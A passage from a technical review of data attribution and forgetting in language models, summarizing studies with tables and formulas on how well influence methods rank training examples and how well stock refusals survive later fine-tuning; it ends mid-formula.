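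To compare methods, Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 100 random halves of its data, five times each. For each half, they added up the scores of its examples to predict how well the models trained on it would do on a given text. The agreement column gives the rank correlation between predictions and results.

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Storage for gradients or curvature | Time for 487 target texts |
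|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, most accurate setting | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoRIF, compact setting | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

EK-FAC agreed best with retraining but was by far the slowest, because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of targets. On OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF cut LoGRA's storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB with a small loss of quality. Preparing the gradients still took about 68 hours. Retraining a model of that size many times was not feasible, so the researchers tested the rankings by taking one training step on the highest-ranked examples and measuring how much the probability of the target answer rose.

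### Self-influence

Self-influence is the estimated effect of training on an example on the model's loss on that same example. The formulas stay the same, with the example as its own target. For TracIn, this gives

$$\text{self-influence}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \,\big\|\nabla L(z, \theta_i)\big\|^2$$

a sum of squared gradient lengths, which makes it a close relative of GraNd. Meeus and colleagues measured self-influence by training 1,000 models, whereas the gradient versions estimate it, and thereby approximate a memorization score, from one run.

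Accounting for curvature can change how examples rank by self-influence. In the two-weight model, the gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have self-influences of 4 and 2 without the inverse Hessian, and 1 and 1.25 with it. The order reverses because the second gradient has a component in the flatter direction, which the inverse Hessian weights more heavily.

Garima and colleagues tested self-influence by changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the most plausible wrong class. TracIn ranked more than 80% of the mislabeled images in its top fifth, while influence functions limited to the network's last layer ranked fewer than half that high. Like the memorization score, self-influence would probably be low for a stock refusal that a model learns from thousands of examples.

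### How far to trust the rankings

One example among thousands usually has a tiny effect, which random differences between training runs can easily hide. Li, Le and colleagues therefore averaged over 50 random seeds in their most direct test. For each seed, they trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences, then chose 50 sequences at random and retrained the model without each of them in turn. This took 2,550 training runs in total. The average rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. Both are far better than chance but leave most of the order unexplained, even in a small, controlled setting.

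Removing a whole group of examples has a larger effect than removing a single example, so it is easier to measure. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used 12 seeds for each filtered dataset. Removing the top-ranked fifth of a harmful dataset reduced misaligned answers from about 45% to 40%, while removing a random fifth barely changed them. The attribution scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

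Other results are much less favorable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then looked for the training example that most influenced each harmful answer. When half the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods picked a harmful example at least 92% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, they did so between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time. RepSim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, picked a harmful example 97.7% of the time.

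Li, Zhao and colleagues blame errors in approximating the curvature, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behavior. The harmful examples mattered as a group, since fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the model almost entirely safe. However, the test assumes the most influential example is always a harmful one and does not check this by retraining.

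RepSim may also succeed more by finding examples on similar topics than by finding examples that influenced the model. In the GPT-2 experiment, its agreement with retraining was only 0.01. On OLMo-3-7B, a judge model rated RepSim's top examples as more relevant than LoGRA's, but a training step on them raised the probability of the target answer only about a quarter as much as a step on LoGRA's. LoGRA's results could also be strange. For a question about a group of matrices, its top training example was a refusal to look up Wonder Woman's Amazon password.

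Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts that could only have come from certain training documents, so the correct sources did not have to be assumed. They then measured the share of a fact's $N$ source documents that each method ranked in its top $N$. With one document per fact, the share was about 0.9 for TRAK, a projection method, and 0.70 for EK-FAC. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it fell below 0.1 for TRAK and to 0.45 for EK-FAC. A keyword search did well throughout, because the documents contained distinctive names.

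Part of the trouble is that only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and the usual score averages them with all the others. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token, then

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

When $p = 0.99$, the gradient of the usual loss is 1% of the gradient of the negative log-odds loss. Switching to the negative log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of source documents found, with increases of 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In a retraining test on a separate set of facts, removing the top documents chosen by EK-FAC lowered accuracy by 46% with both changes and by 30% without them.

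The same problem could affect stock refusals. After safety training, a model may assign a probability close to 1 to nearly every token of a stock refusal. Attribution with the usual loss could then give very low scores to the examples that taught the model to produce it.

The benefit of correcting for curvature also varies. The correction made a large difference for GPT-2 small, but Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than the cosine similarity of gradients, which is their dot product after scaling every gradient to the same length. The scaling itself may help, since *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients can get too much credit. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) omit the curvature correction because they need only a ranking, but curvature can also change a ranking,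 as the two-weight example shows.

How well attribution works depends on the task as well as the method. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased data, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. For now, ranking examples by attribution score is a reasonable way to choose which ones to remove in a retraining experiment, but it doesn't replace the experiment.

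### Choosing the target

A ranking can also mislead because the target number is a poor measure of the behavior. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) measured refusal by the log-probability of the words "I can't". Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused about 63% of their harmful prompts, but this log-probability was very low even for prompts it refused. Their cutoff for predicting a refusal was about −28, a probability below one in a trillion. The model presumably words most of its refusals differently.

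When data attribution targets a model's answer to a single prompt, it tends to favor training examples with similar wording, according to *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method instead targets a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". In retraining tests on four datasets, this approach selected the examples behind harmful behavior better than ordinary influence functions did.

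Paulo and colleagues address the problem by sampling ten answers to each question and weighting each answer's gradient by its alignment score minus the question's average score. Features that all the answers share, such as being in English, then largely cancel out. For refusals, a developer could similarly contrast refusing and complying answers to the same request.

### Broad and narrow support

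Support from many varied training examples is a possible sign that a behavior is not shallow. A model that learned to refuse from such examples may have several independent reasons to do so, and later training that weakens one could leave the others intact. A single change might remove a refusal learned from near-duplicates.

Grosse and colleagues also measured how much individual pretraining sequences influenced a model's answers. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the sequences they scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. Each sequence had a small effect. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many sequences. They studied only pretrained models and did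 not examine how fine-tuning produces refusals.

A researcher could express breadth for a refusal as an effective number of supporting examples, using only the positive scores $I_i$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i I_i\big)^2}{\sum_i I_i^2}$$

If 100 examples have equal scores, this gives 100. If one example scores 50 and fifty others each score 1, it gives about 3.9.

Near-duplicates would distort the count, since 100 copies of one example count the same as 100 different examples. When the scores use the inverse Hessian, near-duplicates also lower each other's scores, much as they lower memorization scores, because more copies increase the curvature along their shared gradient. The researcher would need to group similar examples, add up the scores within each group and then count the groups. For safety data, it makes sense to group by prompt and by response separately, because a thousand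 varied prompts may all have the same stock refusal.

Yu and colleagues found that standard attribution methods missed more of the source documents as the number of documents per fact rose, so these methods could make a refusal supported by many training examples look as if only a few support it. The breadth of support may also partly reflect the number of safety examples, which is much easier to count.

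Li, Le and colleagues found a case of concentrated influence in OLMo-3-7B. A single fine-tuning example, in which the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies with a harmful request, ranked first for many different sensitive prompts under both LoRIF and LoGRA. The behavior in this case is compliance, however, and they did not measure how much of the total influence came from that example.

Habibi and colleagues came closer to answering this question for refusals. They estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change a simple model of refusal built from 75 internal features. But they simulated the steps on a finished model, so the scores do not identify the examples that originally taught that model to refuse. They also put "I can't provide this." at the start of all 100 refusals in the set, so it can't be used to compare varied wording with stock wording. They did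 not measure how broadly each refusal was supported or how well it lasted through further fine-tuning, so the idea that broadly supported refusals last longer remains a hypothesis.

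## Predicting which examples a language model will forget

Forgetting is harder to track in a language model than in an image classifier. Researchers can test a classifier after each of a hundred epochs, and the same trained network always gives a photograph the same single label. A language model may get only an epoch or two of safety training, and it answers a dangerous request in free text that varies from one sample to the next. Studies of forgetting in language models therefore mostly compare answers before and after a whole round of later training, and they need a way to tell a lost behavior from random variation between samples.

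### Sampling noise in refusals

Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time, and later training leaves that rate exactly as it was. A researcher samples one answer before the training and one after it. The chance of seeing a refusal and then compliance is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$$

Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 90 will look forgotten although the model has not changed. About 90 others will go from compliance to refusal, so the average refusal rate will stay about the same and won't reveal the problem.

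These false alarms are most common on borderline prompts. If a prompt's refusal rate $p$ stays the same, the probability of a false alarm is $p(1-p)$, which is 1% when $p$ is 0.99 and 24% when $p$ is 0.6. Any score that singles out borderline prompts, such as low confidence, would therefore seem to predict forgetting even if the model forgot nothing.

Taking the majority of five answers both before and after training cuts false alarms from 9% to about 0.9% when $p$ is 0.9, but only from 24% to 22% when $p$ is 0.6. For borderline prompts, a better method is to estimate the refusal rate from many samples before and after training and compare the two rates.

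*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much refusals vary across random seeds and temperatures. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking each token.) Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one label across the 20 answers.

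Randomness in sampling explains much of this, but not all. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable token, yet 5% to 12% of prompts still got different labels across the five seeds. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. The amount of variation also depends on which judge is used. For the same Llama-3.1-8B answers, labels changed on 27% of prompts with one judge and 32% with another.

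A single answer from Llama-3.1-8B matched the label from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. That is accurate enough for estimating an average refusal rate, but much less so for studying which refusals disappear, because refusals that are really lost may be no more common than wrong labels.

### Counting losses and gains separately

Multiple-choice tests avoid the need for a judge but have their own source of noise, since a model can guess correctly. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for guessing and track each question separately. If $N$ is the number of questions, they define

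$$F = \frac{\text{questions right before and wrong after}}{N} \qquad BT = \frac{\text{questions wrong before and right after}}{N}$$

$F$ is forgetting, and $BT$ is backward transfer, which here means old questions that the model newly gets right. The usual comparison of average accuracy measures only the difference between them.

The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. Each lucky guess then comes with $k-1$ unlucky ones, so at accuracy $a$ the share of lucky answers is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. The forgetting to expect from chance alone is the share of lucky answers before training times the share of wrong answers after it:

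$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

Subtracting this from $F$ gives the chance-adjusted value. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no answer changes from wrong to right, so that $F$ is 10%. The lucky share before training is $0.2/3$, or 6.7%, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 2%, which leaves adjusted forgetting of 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

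The correction is probably too small because it treats a lucky guess before training and an error afterward as independent. If the model had to guess on a question before training, it will likely have to guess again afterward. If it still had to guess on every such question, three-quarters of the lucky answers would become wrong, which would be 5% of all questions in this example instead of 2%.

Harmon and colleagues applied the adjusted measures to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. The figures below are percentages of questions.

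| Later training | Resulting model | Forgotten | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | s1.1-7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
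| Reasoning training of a chat model, much varied data | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's adjusted accuracy by a net of about 3.5 points, but the model forgot the answers to 8.2% of questions. Larger models usually forgot less. In the s1.1 series, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion.

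Some of these losses are formatting errors. The Nemotron models often put their answers inside program code or gave a number where the test required a letter. Sampling noise also remains after the correction. Harmon and colleagues suspect that further training barely changed one 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2, yet it still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. This gives a rough idea of the noise in the other figures.

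The formula doesn't work for refusals because a free-form answer has no fixed number of options to guess from. A researcher could instead measure the baseline by sampling the unchanged model twice and counting how many prompts go from refusal to compliance. Only lost refusals beyond that count would be evidence of forgetting.

### An attempt to predict forgetting from confidence and learning order

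*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2024) tests whether properties of a task or an example predict what a language model forgets. It uses the base version of Llama 2 7B and reports 21 tasks, although it lists only 19. The tasks range from science questions to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and one, ToxiGen, concerns toxic statements. Every question has two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

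For each task, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 correctly answered questions. Then they fine-tuned it again on the same questions with answers chosen at random, and tested it on new questions from the task. They report the result as a forget ratio:

$$\text{forget ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{tuned}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{tuned}} - 0.5}$$

Here $a_{\text{tuned}}$ is accuracy after the correct answers and $a_{\text{after}}$ is accuracy after the random ones. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the ratio is 0.5, because the model has lost half its advantage over guessing.

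Accuracy on new questions fell to 50% for several tests of sentence meaning, but was still 86% for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and 77% for ToxiGen. On those two tasks, the model had learned the random answers to the training questions but still answered most similar questions correctly. Training on random answers to science questions could even leave accuracy on other science questions intact while severely reducing it on tests of sentence meaning. Forgetting depended more on which task was tested than on which task had the random answers. The pattern was similar with 100 training questions, with reversed instead of random answers, and in two other models, GPT-J-6B and GPT-2.

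Zhang and colleagues found that a task's difficulty, measured by accuracy after fine-tuning, did not predict forgetting. The model forgot ARC Challenge more completely than the easier ARC Easy, but other pairs of tasks did not follow this pattern. Confidence, measured as the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, was a somewhat better predictor. The model tended to forget tasks on which it had been less confident. Zhang and colleagues write in their conclusion that confidence was not predictive, but in their abstract and results they describe it as a weak or partial predictor. The model also forgot a task more readily if its internal activations varied little from one question to the next. Both relationships are uncertain because they are based on only about 20 tasks.

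Within a task, none of these measures predicted which examples the model would forget. The model was no less likely to forget answers it had given confidently than ones it had given hesitantly. Confidence is one of the most common difficulty scores, so this is a serious problem for using such scores as warnings about individual refusals.

The researchers also compared the order in which the model learned examples with the order in which it forgot them. An example counted as learned once the right answer's probability reached 0.6, and as forgotten once it fell to 0.6 or below. The examples that the model learned first tended to be the last it forgot, a modest relationship that was consistent across tasks.

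Even this modest relationship cannot quite be used to forecast forgetting, because it depends on a measurement that a developer could not have in advance. Llama 2 could already do many of the tasks before any fine-tuning, so the researchers measured learning order by how quickly the model relearned each example in a third round of training, after the random answers had made it forget.

Training on random answers also targets a skill much more directly than harmless fine-tuning does. Harmless data usually contain no wrong answers to the old questions, just as they contain no compliance with dangerous requests. The experiment is therefore closer to fine-tuning a model on harmful answers than to fine-tuning it on general instructions.

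The forgetting was also shallow. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes worked about as well after the random-answer training as before it, even on tasks where the model's own answers had become random.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) follows this difference over time in small models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on sequences from the same grammar with some rules deleted. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their own output, but lost the ability to interpret text that used them only after much longer fine-tuning. A predictor of lost refusals may therefore be a poor predictor of lost internal knowledge, and vice versa.

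### Forecasting from pairs of examples

Another approach is to observe what a model forgets in some later training runs and use that to predict what it will forget in others. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tested three instruction-trained models, BART0 and two sizes of FLAN-T5, with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They corrected each model's mistakes one at a time, using a few dozen training steps for each. After each correction, they checked 3,600 examples from the model's earlier training and typically found that 1% to 10% of the answers that had been right were now wrong.

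Human readers often could not see why a model forgot a particular example. When FLAN-T5 learned the right answer to a question about research methods, it began to say that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were not duplicates. This happened because the correction lowered the logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities) of "not" and "duplicates" by different amounts. The difference did not affect the research question, where neither word was a plausible answer. But part of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two words had nearly equal logits, and reversed which one scored higher.

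Jin and Ren compared three ways of forecasting whether learning example $i$ will make the model forget example $j$:

- The frequency rule ignores example $i$. It flags example $j$ if earlier corrections made the model forget it often enough.
- The logit method estimates how much of the change in example $i$'s logits will carry over to example $j$.
- The representation method trains a language model to turn each example, with its answer, into a list of numbers $h$, and computes

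$$\Pr(j \text{ forgotten}) = \sigma(h_j \cdot h_i + b_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the log-odds that earlier corrections made the model forget example $j$. The dot product only has to capture what the frequency of forgetting misses.

They graded the forecasts by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that the model forgot) and recall (the share of forgotten examples that the forecaster flagged). A perfect forecast scores 100.

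| Forecaster | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency rule | 55.8 | 48.4 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Logit method | 57.2 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 31.4 |
| Representation method | 67.2 | 51.5 | 48.7 | 43.0 |

The representation method scored highest in every column, but for FLAN-T5 it beat the frequency rule by only 1.6 to 4.7 points. Most of these methods' ability to forecast forgetting in FLAN-T5 came from the record of which examples it had forgotten before. On kinds of tasks that the forecaster was not trained on, the representation method's score for BART0 fell from 75.1 to 50.1, and to 34.9 without the frequency term.

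Imperfect forecasts still helped prevent forgetting. When Jin and Ren corrected a series of mistakes in FLAN-T5 3B, the model lost 4.4% of its earlier right answers. Mixing in randomly chosen old examples reduced this to 1.9%, and mixing in the examples that the representation method predicted the model would forget reduced it to 0.1%.

### Fragile examples and damaging tasks

The success of the frequency rule suggests that some examples are easily forgotten whatever the model learns next. In a larger study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) estimated how far this is true. They fine-tuned OLMo models, whose training data are public, separately on each of 85 tasks. After each run, they measured how much the loss had risen on each of about 140,000 documents from the pretraining data. The results form a table $Z$ with a row for each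 task and a column for each document.

They then approximated the table by a sum of simple patterns:

$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i^{(1)}\beta_j^{(1)} + \alpha_i^{(2)}\beta_j^{(2)} + \dots + \alpha_i^{(r)}\beta_j^{(r)}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the forgetting of document $j$ after task $i$, and the number of terms $r$ is called the rank. With a single term, each document has a fixed susceptibility $\beta_j$ and each task a fixed strength $\alpha_i$. For example, take three documents with susceptibilities of 1, 2 and 4, and two tasks with strengths of 0.1 and 0.3:

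| | Document A | Document B | Document C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Task 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The second task does three times as much damage as the first, but both hurt C most and A least. One list of fragile documents would work for every future task if this order held. But if a third task hurt A most and C least, describing the table would require a second term, and which documents were fragile would depend on the task.

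A single term accounted for more than half of the variation in the OLMo tables, and three terms accounted for at least 69%. Forgetting thus depends heavily on the example, but also on the task being learned. Part of what the single term explains is that some tasks cause more forgetting than others, which a score for examples cannot capture. The other terms describe interactions between examples and tasks. For instance, OLMo-7B forgot pages from the programming site Stack Overflow less after learning to summarize and more after learning certain paraphrasing tasks.

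The interactions seem to matter more in newer models. On 19 tasks, three terms explained over 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% for OLMo-7B and about 65% for OLMo2. If that trend has continued, a fixed list of fragile examples would be less reliable for current models.

It is much harder to explain why a particular task makes a model forget a particular document. Jin and Ren tried similarity of wording, similarity of internal representations and the dot product of gradients, but none correlated with forgetting above 0.1 in absolute value. The correlation for gradients was 0.06, so comparing the gradients of refusals with those of later training data may be a poor way to predict which refusals will be lost.

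To forecast forgetting from a new task, the researchers measured it on 30 randomly chosen examples and predicted the rest from patterns of forgetting in other tasks, as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from other viewers' ratings. They tested this on OLMo-7B-Instruct, counting an example as forgotten when a right answer turned wrong. The F1 score was 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A simpler model, which adds a number for the task to a number for the example, scored 55.8. This model ranks the examples in the same order for every task, so treating each example's susceptibility to forgetting as fixed worked nearly as well as the full method. On less familiar kinds of task, all the methods scored between 42 and 45.

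Jin and Ren obtained these susceptibilities by fine-tuning the model on many other tasks and observing what it forgot, not from records of the original training. A developer could do the same for refusals by running a dozen trial fine-tunings on harmless datasets and counting how often each refusal disappeared. This would take more computation than logging learning speed, but there is better evidence for it in language models. However, the studies covered general documents and ordinary language tasks, so it is still unknown whether refusals have stable susceptibilities too.

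### Forecasting from the start of a run

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) asked how much they could learn about forgetting from measurements at the start of a single fine-tuning run. They used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and tracked 64 facts in each run. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, so the model has forgotten the fact when the margin drops below zero.

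They nudged the model's weights slightly in several directions and recorded how each margin responded. These responses predicted the effects of other small nudges well, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. They also used this method to make five preregistered predictions about forgetting, but all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had used to check the method. This may also help explain why gradients did so poorly in Jin and Ren's study, since a gradient describes the effect of only a very small change.

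Su and Zhang had more success in identifying facts that would survive. They did one reference run on the new data and noted how close each margin came to zero. Call that distance $a$, and let $R$ measure how much the margin's response to nudges changed during the run. If $a$ is larger than $R$, the estimated chance of forgetting the fact in another run on the same data is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\big(V + c\,(a-R)/3\big)}\right)$$

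where $V$ is the estimated variance that comes from the random order of the data and $c$ is the largest change that one training step can cause. With the invented values $a = 1$, $V = 0.04$ and $c = 0.05$, the bound is about 3% if $R$ is 0.4 and 18% if $R$ is 0.6. The researchers certified a fact as safe if its bound was below 5%.

The formula is a proven bound only for a simplified version of the model, so the paper also tests it on new runs. The models did not forget a certified fact in any of 34,256 checks, each covering one fact in one run. However, the method certified only 24% of the facts that had survived the reference run, and most of the others survived the new runs too. It can show that some facts are safe, but it predicts poorly which ones the model will forget. It also requires the later dataset, and the measurements take about as much computation as 38 ordinary runs.

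Predicting forgetting requires knowing the training settings as well as the later dataset. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler combination scored only about 1 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on tests of earlier abilities such as coding and following instructions. Higher learning rates also caused more forgetting in the study's main experiments, where the average for earlier abilities included refusing harmful prompts and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. The training method matters too. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models and found that supervised fine-tuning changed general behavior more than DPO did. Both studies report averages, so they do not show whether gentler training preserves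 the same examples that harsher training makes a model forget.

### How much of the image result carries over

For images, Hacohen and Tuytelaars found a correlation of 0.995 between how quickly models learned examples and how well they remembered them. In language models, the relationship has the same direction but is weaker. Part of the difference is statistical, because Hacohen and Tuytelaars compared group averages, while Zhang and colleagues compared single examples.

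There is probably a real difference as well. The image networks started from random weights, so an image's learning speed reflected how hard it was to learn from scratch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a language model already has. If so, the order of learning reflects the model's starting point more than the examples. The same would apply to safety training, because a base model can already finish a refusal it has begun.

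The older idea of counting forgetting events has carried over better to language models. The frequency rule and the OLMo tables both show that examples a model has forgotten after learning one thing are more likely to be forgotten after it learns another. But those counts come from later fine-tuning, whereas Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting during the original training run.

The most encouraging result for safety may be that confidence helped somewhat to predict which tasks Llama 2 forgot, although it did not help to predict which single examples it forgot. A safety behavior, such as refusing to help with weapons, covers hundreds of prompts, so it is more like a task than an example. Averaging scores over a whole behavior could therefore work better than scoring single refusals, but a convincing test would need far more than 20 behaviors.

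## How fast fixed refusals are learned and how well they last

The earlier a model learns an example, the longer it tends to remember it. This tendency is clear in image classifiers and weaker in language models. Fixed refusals, the stock sentences a model gives to many different harmful requests, seem to be an exception. The most direct evidence comes from *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, in which Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly a model fits such refusals and how much safety survives further training on harmless data.

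### Fitting a fixed sentence

Released chat models already rely on stock refusals. When Zhang and colleagues gave two of them 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the replies to harmless instructions and more than 20% of the replies to harmful ones.

To see how a model acquires this habit, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three versions of a mixture of harmful and harmless instructions, which differed only in the replies to the harmful ones. The first version used one fixed refusal, and the second used one fluent sentence unrelated to refusing. The third used what they call natural responses, which address the particular request, explain what is wrong with it and redirect the user. They scored the model's output by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

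Both fixed sentences reached nearly perfect scores within about 100 training steps, on held-out harmful prompts as well as the trained ones. The model learned the refusal about as fast as it learned an arbitrary sentence. Such fast learning is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about harm beyond which prompts should trigger the sentence.

The natural responses scored much lower, but ROUGE-L gives a low score to a safe answer worded differently from the reference. Because a model can explain why a request is dangerous in many good ways, the low scores don't show that it was slow to become safe. A fair comparison of learning speed would have a judge mark each answer safe or unsafe at every checkpoint.

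The researchers also compared the gradients of four kinds of target before any training on them. They used the same four harmful prompts for each kind and looked only at gradients in the output head, the final layer, which produces the logits.

| Target | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine similarity to the fixed-refusal gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
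| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

If the loss is the usual average per token, the model gave a typical token of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 29% for a token of a natural response. So the natural responses were close to what the model would already write, and the fixed refusal was almost as unlikely as the arbitrary sentence.

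A fixed refusal would therefore be rated very hard at the start of training by GraNd, the gradient-norm score, but easy by learning speed, another common score, because the model learns it almost at once. However, the gradient norms come from a single batch of four prompts, and response length may explain part of the gap. The gradients of different tokens can cancel when averaged over a long, varied reply, while those from four copies of one short sentence all point in the same direction.

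### How much safety survives

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained three base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. After each stage, they gave each model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. A judge model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and grades of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The fixed refusals in this test came from a list of stock sentences. A third set of targets were ordinary replies from the chat version of each model.

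The first three numeric columns below are percentages of answers or percentage points, averaged over three random seeds. The last column is retention, the share of the safe answers that remained.

| Model and target | Harmful before | Harmful after | Rise | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat model's replies | 46.5 | 63.8 | 17.3 | 68% |
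| Qwen2.5-7B, natural | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 | 18% |
| Mistral-7B, chat model's replies | 18.3 | 73.2 | 54.9 | 33% |
| Mistral-7B, natural | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B, fixed | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, chat model's replies | 37.7 | 68.7 | 31.0 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, natural | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 | 61% |

Models trained on natural responses ended up safest in all three cases, but they also started safest, so the final level alone is not evidence that their safety lasted better. Neither natural responses nor fixed refusals consistently led to a smaller rise in harmful answers. On Llama, the rise was clearly smaller with natural responses (25.5 points against 38.0), but on Qwen it was larger (29.9 against 25.6). The 3-point difference on Mistral is within the variation between seeds.

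The rise is also a flawed measure, because a model that starts out less safe has less safety to lose. With fixed refusals, Qwen initially gave safe answers to only about half the requests. Retention accounts for this, and fixed refusals had the lowest retention on all three models. On Qwen, the chat model's ordinary replies lasted better than natural responses, and on Mistral the two lasted equally well. The table therefore supports the claim that fixed refusals are fragile more strongly than the claim that natural responses are the most durable alternative.

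In a second test, Zhang and colleagues instead continued training two of the Llama models on 7,473 school arithmetic problems. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model trained on fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one trained on natural responses, so retention was 27% and 51%. But the grading rubric counted any reply that failed to provide the harmful content as a refusal, including replies that missed the point. By that standard, the base model refused 43% of the requests with no safety training. Both models ended below that level, so the arithmetic training did more than undo the safety training. It probably also made the models more likely to answer any request directly.

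The advantage was much smaller with preference training. The researchers used DPO to compare pairs chosen for natural, helpful safe answers with the original pairs from a safety dataset. After the Alpaca training, harmful answers rose more with the natural pairs for the Alpaca-7B model (26.3 points against 20.5) and slightly more for Vicuna (42.3 against 41.0), but less for Mistral (71.1 against 75.3). Retention differed by no more than about 4 points in any model. The original pairs were not all stock refusals, so the comparison tests how to choose safe answers and is weaker evidence about fixed refusals.

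### Perplexity as a warning sign

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a safety response lasts better if the original model already found it likely. They measure this by perplexity, which for a response of $n$ tokens is

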